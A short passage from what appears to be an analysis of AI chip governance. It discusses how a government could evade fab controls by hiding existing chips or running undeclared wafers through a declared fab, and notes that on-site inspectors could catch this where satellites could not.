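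Even so, few governments would build a secret fab while easier options existed. Hiding existing chips takes only a building and a power supply, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before fab controls do. A government that wanted new chips could also run undeclared wafers through a declared fab, where the machines, staff and chemical deliveries would raise no suspicion. Inspectors inside the plant could catch that by comparing wafers, rejected dies and memory deliveries, but satellites could not.
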